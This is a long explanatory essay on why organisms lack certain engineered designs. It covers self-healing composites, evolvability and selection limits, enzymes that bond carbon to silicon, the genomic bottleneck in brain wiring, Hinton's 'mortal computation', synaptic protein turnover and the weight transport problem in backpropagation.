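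The main difficulty is with parts that an animal can neither renew nor do without. An elephant has six sets of grinding teeth in its lifetime, and once the last has worn down it can no longer chew properly and may starve. *Issus* planthoppers lose the gears on their hind legs at the final moult. The biologists who described the gears conjectured that this is because a young insect can replace a broken gear tooth at its next moult, whereas an adult cannot.

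An animal can depend on even an essential part that its body never renews, if the part wears slowly enough. The proteins at the centre of the human lens date from before birth, and most people see through them for decades before they cloud. Such a part has to last as long as the animal, or it will limit the animal's life. This requirement rules out far fewer designs than a general need for self-repair would. It could allow a titanium bone, or a wheel of dead horn if the animal could shed it and grow another.

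### Repair and copying in machines

Most machines can't repair themselves, so they depend on people to maintain them. According to *Self-healing for the long haul* (Turicek, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), an airliner undergoes a thorough structural inspection every 20 to 24 months, which grounds it for one to four weeks and takes up to 6,000 hours of work.

Their paper describes a material that can repair one common kind of damage. Many aircraft and wind turbine parts are made from layers of fibre in hard plastic. These layers can separate inside the material, where inspectors cannot easily see the split. The team printed lines of a softer plastic between layers of glass fibre and added thin electric heaters. After each split, the heaters warmed the sample to about 130 °C for 15 minutes. The soft plastic melted, flowed into the crack and rejoined the two sides as it cooled.

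An automated rig split the same 5-centimetre length open and healed it 1,000 times in about 40 days. The team measured how much energy it took to reopen the crack and compared this with the energy needed to split an ordinary composite:

| Stage | Energy to split, relative to an ordinary composite |
|---|---|
| New | About 300 per cent |
| After the first repair | About 175 per cent |
| Best repair (7th) | Over 230 per cent |
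| 100th repair | 180 per cent |
| 505th repair | Just below 100 per cent |
| 1,000th repair | 60 per cent |

These results look better compared with an ordinary composite than with the material's own condition when new. The material recovered a little under 60 per cent of its original resistance to splitting after the first repair and about 20 per cent after the last. Still, it remained at least as hard to split as an ordinary composite for about 500 repairs, and earlier work had reached only 100.

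Turicek and colleagues calculate that one repair every three months would keep the material above the ordinary level for over 125 years, and they conclude that the method effectively eliminates splitting between layers as a cause of failure. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the test pulled the layers apart in only one direction and did not cover broken fibres or cracks in the hard plastic. The test also fitted a century of repairs into 40 days, so it cannot show how the material would age over a real century. One member of the team is named on the patent and founded the company that licenses it.

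Unlike bone, the composite has no sensors, so someone has to decide when to switch on the heaters. It also reuses the same soft plastic for each repair, and broken glass fibres build up in the crack and block the places where the plastic could bond. In bone, cells remove the damaged material and blood brings fresh supplies. An expert quoted by Flight Safety Australia says that most current self-healing systems restore only part of the original strength, and that weight, complexity and the need for regulatory approval also limit their use.

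Organisms are much further ahead still at copying themselves. In good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes into two cells, each with all the machinery it needs to divide again. The team needed a printer with a nozzle at 190 °C, a vacuum pump, ovens and a diamond saw to make their composite, and the composite cannot produce any of this equipment. This hardly matters to an airline, because a factory can supply another part.

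## Unbuildable, unreachable or not worth having

Nobody knows why no organism grows a copper wire, or why no animal has a wheel made of dead horn. Organisms might be unable to build such a part, natural selection might be unable to reach it, or it might not be useful. The absence alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but each predicts a different result if someone removes the suspected obstacle.

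### Lifting one limit at a time

If organisms lack a design because it would not help them, it should evolve once the environment changes to make it useful. If selection cannot reach the design, making it more useful will do little, but an organism given all the necessary genes at once should build it and pass it on. If cells cannot build the design, it should appear only while people supply the missing material, heat or tools.

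| Reason for the absence | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of use | The environment, so that the design pays | The design evolves, usually in small steps |
| Selection limit | The genes, all at once | Cells build the design, and selection keeps it where it helps |
| Construction limit | The materials or tools available | The design lasts only as long as the outside help |

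These tests are hard to carry out. Nobody can write the genes for a wheel, for example. A design can also be missing for two reasons at once, in which case removing one obstacle still leaves the other.

Even a test that researchers can run may mislead them. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks that held a little glucose and much more citrate, which this bacterium normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. The citrate was there from the start, yet only one population evolved the ability to use it, after about 31,500 generations. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted the experiment from frozen ancestors, only cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, apparently because an earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve.

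This looks like a selection limit, but how hard it was to evolve citrate use depended on the food available. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave *E. coli* citrate as nearly its only food and isolated 46 mutants that could eat it. The ability took only a few mutations, and the quickest mutant appeared after about 12 generations. Lenski's cells, which almost never evolved the ability, got fresh glucose every day, so a mutant that used citrate poorly probably gained little from it.

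### Why fitted parts resist evolution

Eric Drexler gave a general reason to expect selection limits in machinery in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity*. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reprints his summary. Mutations are uncoordinated, so an evolvable system must regularly tolerate significant changes to its structure without matching changes elsewhere, and must occasionally benefit from them. Drexler counts a change as tolerated only if the system still works and remains competitive after it. Engineers can instead change many parts together, and a design that would fail if built can still lead them to one that works.

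A ball bearing, for example, jams if only its balls get larger and rattles if only its outer ring does. A larger bearing needs new balls, two new rings and a new housing at the same time.

A rough calculation shows how severe this requirement is. Suppose that each necessary mutation has a chance μ of arising in one cell division, and that k of them must arise together because any one alone would be fatal. Then, on average,

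cell divisions needed = 1 / μᵏ

In *E. coli*, a particular letter of DNA changes about once in 10¹⁰ divisions, which a small flask of bacteria can supply. Two particular changes at once would take 10²⁰ divisions, and three would take 10³⁰, roughly the number of bacteria alive on Earth. Multiplying the odds this way overstates the difficulty when single changes are harmless, because a harmless mutation can persist until another joins it. Sex can also combine mutations from two parents. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for closely fitted parts, where most single changes do harm.

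Futurismic illustrates the argument by saying that a processor stops working if it loses any part, while a brain can lose some parts and carry on. One reader pointed out that a computer can run with a damaged disk or a dead port. Another complained of a double standard, in which an organism passes if it survives and reproduces but a machine fails if it is less than perfect. These are fair criticisms of the illustration, but they weaken Drexler's argument less, because he requires organisms to compete and not just survive. His argument is also about changes to an inherited design, not damage to one finished copy.

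Some engineered systems can be changed piece by piece. Programmers, for example, routinely replace one module of a large program and leave the rest alone. Calcott (2014) uses engineering examples to dispute several common contrasts between engineering and evolution. Drexler's contrast is really between loosely and tightly fitted systems, and engineers can build either.

### Changing many parts with one mutation

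The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, published a reply to his paper. The reply calls the two styles of design O-style, for organic, and M-style, for mechanical, and accepts that M-style bodies need coordinated changes. But mutations happen in the genome, not in the body. Suppose a machine grows from compressed instructions, one of which determines the width of all its pipes. A single mutation could then replace quarter-inch pipes with half-inch ones, along with their valves, fittings and supports, when it might otherwise have taken ten separate mutations. By the formula above, the single mutation would take 10¹⁰ cell divisions, and the ten together would take 10¹⁰⁰.

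Real genomes do some of this. In some cats, a change to one letter of DNA produces extra toes with bones, blood vessels and nerves. The genome has no separate plan for the extra toe's vessels; tissue short of oxygen releases signals that attract them. Nerve cells send out more branches than the body needs and lose those that fail to connect. In *Evolvability*, Kirschner and Gerhart (1998) include this exploratory growth among the properties that make animals easy to modify. Another is weak linkage, in which a simple signal triggers a response that the receiving cells have already prepared, so evolution can attach old responses to new signals. In a passage quoted in *Biological Evolvability*, they say that an evolvable organism needs ways to make mutations less often lethal and to reduce the number of mutations needed for each new trait.

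Shifts in developmental timing give evolution another way to make large changes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe frogs that have lost the tadpole stage and hatch as small frogs, and the axolotl, a salamander that breeds while still in its larval form. An axolotl that receives thyroid hormone loses its gills and turns into a land salamander, so one signal coordinates changes throughout the body. The mathematician John von Neumann similarly recommended that the instructions for self-copying machines list the steps of construction instead of the pieces and how they fit together. Mutations that act early in such a sequence can have large effects, while those that act late make fine adjustments.

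The Foresight reply therefore has a basis in biology, but compression alone is not enough. One wrong bit in a compressed computer file usually garbles much of the file. As the reply says, workable designs have to lie close together among the variants that mutation produces, and the growth process has to translate small genetic changes into sensible bodies. An engineer could design such a process, but in nature it would have to evolve first, and it would probably coordinate only the changes that had been useful in the past.

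Animal development matches living tissues to one another well, which could make a wheel harder to evolve, because vessels and nerves would tend to grow across any joint between living parts. Cells coordinate closely fitted parts most easily when the parts are copies of one another. For example, a virus shell may contain 240 copies of one protein, so a single mutation alters all of them. This may help explain why so much of the precise machinery in organisms, including the bacterial motor, consists of rings of repeated proteins.

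Drexler and Freitas also considered the reverse case, a machine that copies itself but cannot evolve. Drexler concluded that a self-copying system made from nanomachines would not automatically be able to evolve, and that making it able to would be a separate and challenging goal. Freitas and Merkle want designers to avoid giving machines this ability, for safety. They suggest checking the copied instructions and halting construction if anything has changed. If such machines are possible, some designs could grow and reproduce well enough and still be beyond the reach of natural selection.

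### Bonds that no known organism makes

The clearest experiments on missing designs come from chemistry, where researchers can change one protein and measure the result. Carbon and silicon are both common on Earth, yet biologists know of no organism that bonds them directly. In 2016 Jennifer Kan and colleagues, in Frances Arnold's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, reported a protein that can form this bond.

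They began with a hot-spring bacterium's cytochrome c, a small iron-containing protein that normally carries electrons. They supplied it with a silane, which has a silicon atom bonded to hydrogen, and a diazo compound, both manufactured. The diazo compound loses nitrogen at the protein's iron atom and leaves a very reactive carbon there, which inserts between the silicon and the hydrogen.

The natural protein could already do this, but each molecule made only about 40 bonds before it stopped working. The team improved it by directed evolution, in which researchers mutate a gene, test the resulting proteins and use the best one as the parent of the next round. The first useful mutation raised the output about twelvefold. With three mutations, each molecule made more than 1,500 bonds, over 15 times as many as the best synthetic catalysts for the reaction. The protein also worked inside living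 *E. coli*.

In 2017 Kan and colleagues extended the result by evolving the same cytochrome to join carbon to boron inside bacteria, with up to 15,300 bonds per protein molecule. In 2024 Nicholas Sarai and colleagues reported enzymes evolved to break carbon-silicon bonds in siloxanes, which manufacturers use in many consumer products. Breaking such bonds matters almost as much as making them, because organisms that built with a material would often need to take it apart again.

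Selection could hardly have an easier path than three mutations that are each an improvement. Bacteria already had a protein that could form the carbon-silicon bond, but presumably gained nothing from using it that way. The experiment tested only this last step, however. Making a silane from sand requires separating silicon from oxygen, the same obstacle that keeps cells from making elemental silicon. So enzymes that join carbon to silicon were possible but unused, while cells may still be unable to make the silanes those enzymes need.

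The other ingredient is less of a problem. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues engineered *Streptomyces* bacteria that made their own diazo compound and used it in a similar reaction, although the product was a carbon ring with no silicon.

Experiments with new letters of DNA also needed an outside supply of those letters. In 2014 Denis Malyshev and colleagues, in Floyd Romesberg's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute, gave *E. coli* two synthetic building blocks that pair with each other but not with the four natural letters. The cells could not take them up on their own, so the team added a transporter gene from a diatom. The bacteria then copied a loop of DNA that contained one synthetic pair. After about 24 doublings, 86 per cent of the loops still had the pair, so about 99.4 per cent of copies kept it at each doubling. When the supply ran out, natural letters gradually replaced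 the synthetic pair.

The enzymes that copy DNA could therefore handle a pair that was new to them, and one borrowed gene let the cells take in the building blocks, though the cells still could not make them. By the tests above, the new alphabet still faces a construction limit, but a much narrower one than a biologist might have guessed from the alphabet's absence from nature.

### Counting how biology and engineering solve problems

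Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, took a broader approach by comparing large numbers of solutions at once. They found only 12 per cent similarity between the principles biology and technology use to solve problems.

Their method came from TRIZ, a system that the Soviet inventor Genrich Altshuller based on patents. An engineer using TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict between two of 39 parameters, such as strength and weight, then looks up which of 40 "inventive principles" earlier inventors used to resolve it. *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world* (Vincent, 2007) reports that Altshuller and his helpers analysed some 3 million patents. Vincent's group had less time and fewer people, so it sorted solutions by which of six things they changed: substance, structure, energy, space, time or information. According to *The Advanced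 BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, the biological analysis covered 500 phenomena and 270 functions.

Vincent gives force measurement as an example. Engineers usually attach a strain gauge to a part and avoid drilling holes in it, because holes can start cracks. Insects and their relatives have small, carefully shaped holes in the most heavily loaded areas of their shells, and they sense force from how these holes change shape.

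The group also arranged the solutions by size, from nanometres to kilometres. Between a micrometre and a centimetre, technology solved 70 per cent of problems by changing energy in some way, while biology did so in no more than 5 per cent. Vincent explains that the figure does not refer to the amount of energy, so an engineer who saves energy by letting a part resonate also counts as changing it. The comparison is easily misread as showing that organisms use less energy, and *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, which gives 60 per cent for technology, reads it in roughly that way.

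The comparison is good evidence that engineers and organisms often take different approaches, but the 12 per cent figure is much less reliable. In *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, Vincent (2023) admits that he knows of no record of which patents Altshuller's group examined, and that nobody has tested the categories statistically for gaps or overlaps. Heriot-Watt University's *Skimming the top off TRIZ* adds that several pairs of parameters may describe the same conflict. The figure therefore depends heavily on who does the coding. For example, a contracting muscle could count as a change in energy, structure or information.

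The similarity expected by chance also depends on how finely the coders divided the solutions. Two people choosing at random from six equally common categories would agree 17 per cent of the time, but with forty they would agree only 2.5 per cent of the time. A similarity of 12 per cent could therefore be close to chance or well above it.

A low overlap also doesn't show why the methods differ. *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (2009) points out that many engineering methods need extreme temperatures that most organisms could not survive, which limits what organisms can build. Chemistry World raises the objection that nature never had to stop a space shuttle from burning up, so here the difference comes from a lack of use. Vincent answers that biology may still offer a solution, such as a layer that the craft can safely lose, and Russian engineers did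 protect some spacecraft with disposable wood. That is sensible advice to engineers, but it doesn't sort the 88 per cent by cause.

### Metals, wheels and silicon

Engineers can hope to beat evolution where a trait is too recent for selection to have refined it, where selection cannot reach a better arrangement, or where a constraint on organisms, such as the need to make everything from cells, doesn't apply to engineers. Recency doesn't explain any of the designs discussed so far, since cells have handled metal ions for billions of years and animals have moved over land for hundreds of millions. Recency is a better explanation for traits like adults' ability to digest milk, which spread in some human populations within the past 10,000 years and which most people still lack.

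Freedom from a constraint explains more, but it covers two situations. A steelmaker is free of the limits on what cells can build, whereas a cyclist benefits from a road, which changes what is useful.

| Design | Likeliest reason for its absence | What engineers have that organisms lack |
|---|---|---|
| Iron or titanium bones | Construction limit | Smelters |
| Copper wire | Selection or construction limit | Factories, and freedom to redesign |
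| Thick wheel of living tissue | Construction limit | Wheels that need no blood supply |
| Wheel of dead horn for travel | Lack of use in most places, perhaps also a selection limit | Roads |
| Enzymes that join carbon to silicon | Lack of use | A purpose for the product |
| Silanes made from sand | Probably a construction limit | Furnaces and industrial chemistry |

The only selection limits in the table are uncertain ones, even though Dawkins thought a selection limit kept animals from having wheels. This may be partly because such limits are hard to prove. Selection is good at adjusting designs it has already reached. Vincent describes measurements of tomato plants, whose branching came close to the best possible compromise between the total length of the branches and the distance from each leaf to the base. In poor light the plants grew differently but stayed close to it. This is evidence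 against the idea that organisms are merely good enough, but it only compares one branching plant with other possible branching plants, so it can't show whether a plant with a quite different transport system would do better.

Copper wire is probably the easiest of the open cases to test. Researchers could give a bacterium genes for a hollow protein fibre that collects copper ions and passes electrons to them. If the cells made a continuous strand of metal and survived, organisms would lack copper wire either because selection could not reach it or because it was not worth having. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong protein.

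## Growing a brain instead of manufacturing one

A brain wires itself inside a living animal, without metal or any tool to place connections. An adult human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between them.

### How the wiring forms

Most neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, form before birth near fluid-filled spaces deep in the brain. They crawl outwards, many of them along the fibres of supporting cells, and settle in layers. Each neuron then grows a long fibre, the axon, whose tip senses chemicals in the tissue around it. Some attract the tip and others repel it, so the axon can find its way by responding to nearby chemicals.

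In the 1940s the biologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerve fibres grew back to their old targets, and the frogs lunged downwards at food above them. They never learned to correct the mistake. Sperry concluded that fibres and their targets carry matching chemical labels.

Labels bring an axon to roughly the right place, where it forms more synapses than the brain will keep. In the human visual cortex, synapse density peaks in the first year of life and later falls by about 40 per cent. Activity helps determine which synapses survive. If one of a kitten's eyes stays shut for a few weeks early in life, that eye loses most of its connections in the cortex, and connections from the other eye replace them.

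Building a brain from cells also determines much of its hardware. Its signals are slow because ions carry them, moving through salt water and across membranes. Blood has to deliver all its energy, about 20 watts, which is already around a fifth of what a resting body uses. The skull has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. A data centre also has limits on power and cooling, but they are much looser.

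### Why the genome cannot list the connections

DNA has four letters, so each base pair (one letter and its partner on the other strand) can store at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), so it can store at most about 6.4 × 10⁹ bits. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc.

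To list a synapse, the genome would have to name the neuron at the other end. Picking out one neuron from N takes log₂N bits. The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists have mapped completely, makes a useful comparison:

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Synapses | About 7,000 | About 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 36 |
| Bits to list every target | About 58,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
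| Most the genome can hold, in bits | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| List compared with genome | 0.03 per cent | 600,000 times |

A worm could fit its whole wiring list into a tiny part of its genome, and worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human wiring list is far too long to fit in the human genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, made the same calculation with rounder numbers and concluded that the genome is too small by a factor of a million or more, which is slightly above what his own figures give.

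The conclusion does not depend on the exact inputs. If every neuron could connect only to its nearest million neighbours, each target would take 20 bits, and the list would still be over 300,000 times too long for the human genome. Zador mentions the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one, but it would still be about 15,000 times too small for the full list. Storing that list would take 1.8 × 10¹⁵ base pairs of DNA. That much DNA weighs about 2 micrograms, roughly twice as much as a human egg cell, and an embryo would have to copy it at every cell division. Cells therefore cannot build a genome that holds a complete wiring list, so the list's absence is a construction limit.

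The genome instead gives rules, such as connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours. That one short rule can wire a grid of any size, although Zador concedes that such a brain would probably not be very interesting. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* presents a more capable set of rules, which grow a layered network from a single cell. Each unit in the second layer ends up receiving signals from one patch of the first, much as in the early stages of vision.

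A shortage of bits limits how many different brains the genome can specify, but not how intricate each one can be. *Lost in translation* concludes from this shortage that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. That may well be true, but the shortage doesn't prove it, because a short rule, followed exactly, would give everyone the same intricate wiring. Identical twins provide better evidence. Their cortical folds differ despite their matching genomes, presumably because growth is partly random and their experiences differ.

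### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the compression of an animal's inborn abilities into its genome the *genomic bottleneck*. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from this inheritance rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse fostered by the other species still digs like its biological parents.

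In Zador's account, evolution improves the wiring rules over many generations, and each animal then learns from the starting point those rules provide. He suggests that a small genome may even be an advantage, because it has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this idea with two artificial networks. A large one, the p-network, did the task. A much smaller one, the g-network, represented the genome and generated the p-network's weights. In the first test, recognising handwritten digits, each neuron in the p-network had a ten-bit label, with each bit representing the presence or absence of a molecular tag. The g-network took the labels of two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them.

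The team trained the p-network briefly, on 10,000 images, and then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. Next, it replaced the p-network's weights with the g-network's imperfect version and started again. After 500 rounds, the generated weights worked well without any further training:

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training, no compression |
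|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76 per cent | 89 per cent |

Shuvaev and colleagues describe 94 per cent accuracy as almost equal to full training, although it means three times as many errors. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the g-network had captured the pattern of connections and not just the usual range of weights. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing nearly as well as a fully trained one.

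The compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster than others. They had mixed success on new tasks. Weights generated for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. Weights generated for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but a plain copy of the full network's weights did the same.

Compression beat plain copying in two cases. When the team transferred only the first layer of the photograph network, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copied version. The second case was the HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, with network weights compressed only 4.9-fold. Uncompressed networks often learned odd ways to move, such as gliding along upside down, while compressed ones ran normally. When the team raised gravity by half, both did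 badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner because they had no odd movements to unlearn.

These experiments show that a small set of instructions can encode useful and sometimes general abilities, but they are weaker evidence about real brains. The greatest compression they achieved is still more than a hundred times less than a human genome would need, and the g-network sets every weight directly instead of growing anything. The trained weights also feed back into the artificial genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, because what an animal learns does not rewrite its DNA in this way.

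Later work has extended the method. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied it to a network with feedback loops. It found that generated weights performed as well as directly trained ones on both test tasks and were far easier to compress. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome sets only the probability of each weight's possible values, which is closer to the partly random way neurons connect.

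### Whether growth adds information

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* that a brain's wiring contains information that nobody could find by reading the genome. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes him explaining that at each step of growth, active genes make products that change which genes become active next, and that a given step may be possible only once. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, Hiesinger concludes that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy and has no shortcuts. The podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, from Brain Inspired, contrasts this with deep learning, where networks start with very little information in their connections and rely almost entirely on training.

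Rule 110, a simple computer program, shows why there may be no shortcut. It starts with a row of black and white squares and works out each square in the next row from the colours of the square above it and that square's two neighbours. Eight yes-or-no choices define the rule, yet the patterns can become so intricate that no general method predicts a distant row without computing the rows before it.

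Whether growth adds information depends on what "information" means. If it is measured in bits, as it is for the genome, a fixed rule adds none, because anyone who has the rule and the first row can reproduce the pattern exactly. Running the rule only does work that somebody would otherwise have to repeat. Chance and experience do add bits to a brain, because the genome doesn't determine them. Hiesinger's point that growth takes time and energy is therefore well supported, but a claim that growth creates information is true only of the parts that chance or the environment supplies.

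Even if the first brain of some kind has to grow step by step, a second one might not. Anyone can copy the millionth row of Rule 110 without computing the others. Training an artificial network is also a long process in which each step depends on the last, but the result is a file that a computer can duplicate in minutes. The plain copying in the house-number test worked this way, since the new network benefited from the photograph training without repeating it. Copying does not help someone who has yet to build the first successful system, but it does mean that a machine's designers need to go through the process only once, provided that they can read the result.

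### Why knowledge dies with a brain

Nobody can read all the synapse strengths from a living brain. These depend on each synapse's size, its receptors and many other molecules, and no instrument can measure all of them throughout the brain. Zador describes a project to map every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Researchers have since published a map of such a block, but they had to cut the tissue into thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that block.

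Even a perfect record of a brain's synapses would be hard to use. Two human brains do not match neuron for neuron, so most synapses in one have no exact counterpart in the other. Roundworms of the same strain do have matching neurons, so one worm's synapses could at least be mapped onto another's. Surgeons also have no way to set billions of human synapses to chosen strengths, or to restore a brain from a backup after a stroke.

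*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) uses the term *mortal computation* for systems whose knowledge is lost when their hardware fails. Hinton points out that digital computers need precise manufacture and a great deal of energy, but this lets the same model run on many different machines. An analogue device could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, but whatever it learned would depend on those quirks and would be lost when it broke.

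*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general intelligence may need hardware whose knowledge can't be copied, and that saving energy is a good reason to want it. If engineers built such hardware, a factory could make machines whose knowledge is lost when they fail, as a brain's is when it dies. Growth is therefore only one way to produce knowledge that nobody can copy.

A mortal system can still teach another by having it imitate the teacher's outputs, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Speech conveys roughly 40 bits a second, so a person who somehow knew their own wiring list would need about 3 million years to recite it. Teaching works without the list because the pupil already shares a language and a good deal of knowledge with the teacher, and the pupil's own brain works out how to change its synapses.

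Identical digital models can directly share what they learn. Each copy studies different data and calculates how its weights should change, then all the copies apply the average change. If one copy calculates that a weight should rise by 0.03 and another that it should fall by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. This works because each weight has the same role in every copy. Hinton also lists the ability to use backpropagation as an advantage of digital machines, but that concerns the learning rule rather than copying.

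In his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (abstract published by the University of Bristol), Hinton said that averaging makes digital models millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. This is plausible for raw data, since a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would exchange 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in one round, which would take more than 12,000 years to convey in speech. The advantage in useful knowledge is probably much smaller, because many of those bits presumably repeat what other copies also found.

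A Korean commentator argues in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") that Hinton gives a misleading picture of current systems. A chatbot does not usually update its weights as it talks to people. It uses the recent conversation to answer, while most learning happens before release. The commentator also doubts that copies could combine conflicting changes, and notes that different chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation.

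The first criticism is fair, and it rules out the idea that information given to one deployed chatbot immediately reaches all the others. The other two are less serious. Averaging can resolve conflicting changes, and developers routinely average changes across many chips during training, where small rounding errors do little harm. Copies that train separately for a long time are harder to merge, because corresponding weights can take on different roles. Hinton's comparison therefore holds for training and for duplicating a finished model, but it describes models in everyday use much less well.

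### Memories that outlast their materials

A synapse has to keep its strength while the cell replaces its proteins. *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* reports how quickly cultured neurons replace them. The researchers fed the cells amino acids containing heavier atoms and tracked how fast the older, lighter proteins disappeared. The cells replaced half of their PSD-95, which helps hold receptors in place at the synapse, in 88 hours. Replacing half took 91 hours for part of an enzyme that strengthens synapses and 38 hours for part of a receptor.

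Measurements from 2003 had given only 8, 14 and 13 hours for the same three proteins. In that experiment, the cells had just 12 hours to take up a radioactive label, so most of the label went into proteins that cells make and discard quickly.

Even the slower rates leave little of the original material. With a half-life of 88 hours, about 0.3 per cent of the PSD-95 remains after 30 days. A typical synapse has around 300 copies of this protein, so on average about one would be left. *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues* gives lifetimes of about a day to a few weeks for most proteins in cultures and living animals, though a few last far longer, including some in the insulation around nerve fibres. Turnover is needed for more than repair. According to *DELTA*, which describes a method for measuring turnover across the brain, lasting changes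 in synaptic strength require cells both to make proteins and to break them down.

In 1984 Francis Crick proposed how a memory could survive this replacement. In his proposal, a protein consists of two identical halves, each of which can carry a small chemical mark. An enzyme adds the mark to an unmarked half, but only if the other half already has one. When the cell replaces one half of a marked protein, the enzyme marks the new half. A protein with no marks stays unmarked. The pair can therefore store one bit for much longer than either half lasts.

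The memory fails only if the cell replaces the second half before the enzyme has marked the first. If a half lasts for an average time L, and marking takes a much shorter time m, then

average survival of the memory = L² / 2m

A half-life of 88 hours corresponds to an average lifetime of 127 hours. The memory would last about 55 years on average if marking took one minute, and about five and a half years if it took ten. Crick's protein was hypothetical, so these numbers only illustrate that parts lasting days can store something for decades. Engineers use the same formula for a pair of mirrored computer disks, where someone replaces a failed disk and copies the data back from the working one.

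Experiments on mice now support a related mechanism. In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas and colleagues reported that an enzyme called PKMζ, which keeps synapses strong, binds to a protein called KIBRA at recently active synapses. New copies of the enzyme might end up at the right synapses by binding to the same KIBRA proteins as the old copies. Drugs that kept PKMζ and KIBRA apart disrupted month-old memories. But mice without the enzyme can still form long-term memories, so this can't be the only way brains retain them.

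Computers also have to renew what they store. Their main working memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip typically rewrites it about 16 times a second. Unlike a brain, a computer can also send what it stores to another machine.

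## Whether brain tissue limits the learning rule

A brain cannot copy its synapses to another brain, but this limit affects knowledge only after the brain has acquired it. Growth might also restrict how a brain learns. For forecasts such as Forethought's, it matters which of the brain's limits affect its learning algorithm and which affect only the tissue that runs it.

### Task, rule and hardware

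The task is what a system has to get right, such as naming the object in a photograph. The hardware carries out the learning rule, and one rule can run on very different hardware. A person with pencil and paper could train a small neural network by the same method as a data centre and get the same weights, though it would take much longer.

Many limits on brain tissue, such as slow signals and a power supply of 20 watts, restrict how much a brain can learn in a day but don't by themselves determine whether a given synapse should get stronger or weaker. A physical limit constrains the learning rule only if it prevents the tissue from computing certain changes to its synapses. The most likely limit of this kind is that a synapse can respond only to signals physically present at it. A rule that uses only those signals is called a local rule.

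### How backpropagation assigns blame

Engineers train almost all large neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. The smallest network that shows the method has one input x, one hidden unit and one output y, joined in a row by two weights:

y = w2 × w1 × x

Suppose that x is 1, w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 0.8. The output is then 0.4. If the target is 1, the error e is 0.6. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly that weight affects the output:

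change in w2 = η × e × w1 × x

change in w1 = η × e × w2 × x

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. With η = 0.1, w2 rises by 0.030 and w1 by 0.048. This raises the output to 0.455, and further steps bring it to 1.

The first formula is local because the error occurs at the output, and w1 × x is the activity that arrives there from the hidden unit. The second is not local because the change in w1 depends on w2, which in a brain would be the strength of a different synapse on a different neuron.

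A real neuron has thousands of outgoing connections, and backpropagation would need the strength of every one. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

blame for a neuron = sum over its targets of (weight to the target × blame for the target)

The full formula also multiplies this sum by how responsive the neuron was at the time. A computer can do this calculation easily because its processors can read all the weights from memory. Synapses transmit in one direction, and Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that there is no known pathway for synapses to send their strengths to other synapses or neurons. Stephen Grossberg named this the *weight transport problem*.

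Neurons carry some substances back along their axons, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) point out in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than forward signals. A second set of neurons could carry the errors back instead, but every synapse on the return path would then need the same strength as its counterpart on the forward path.

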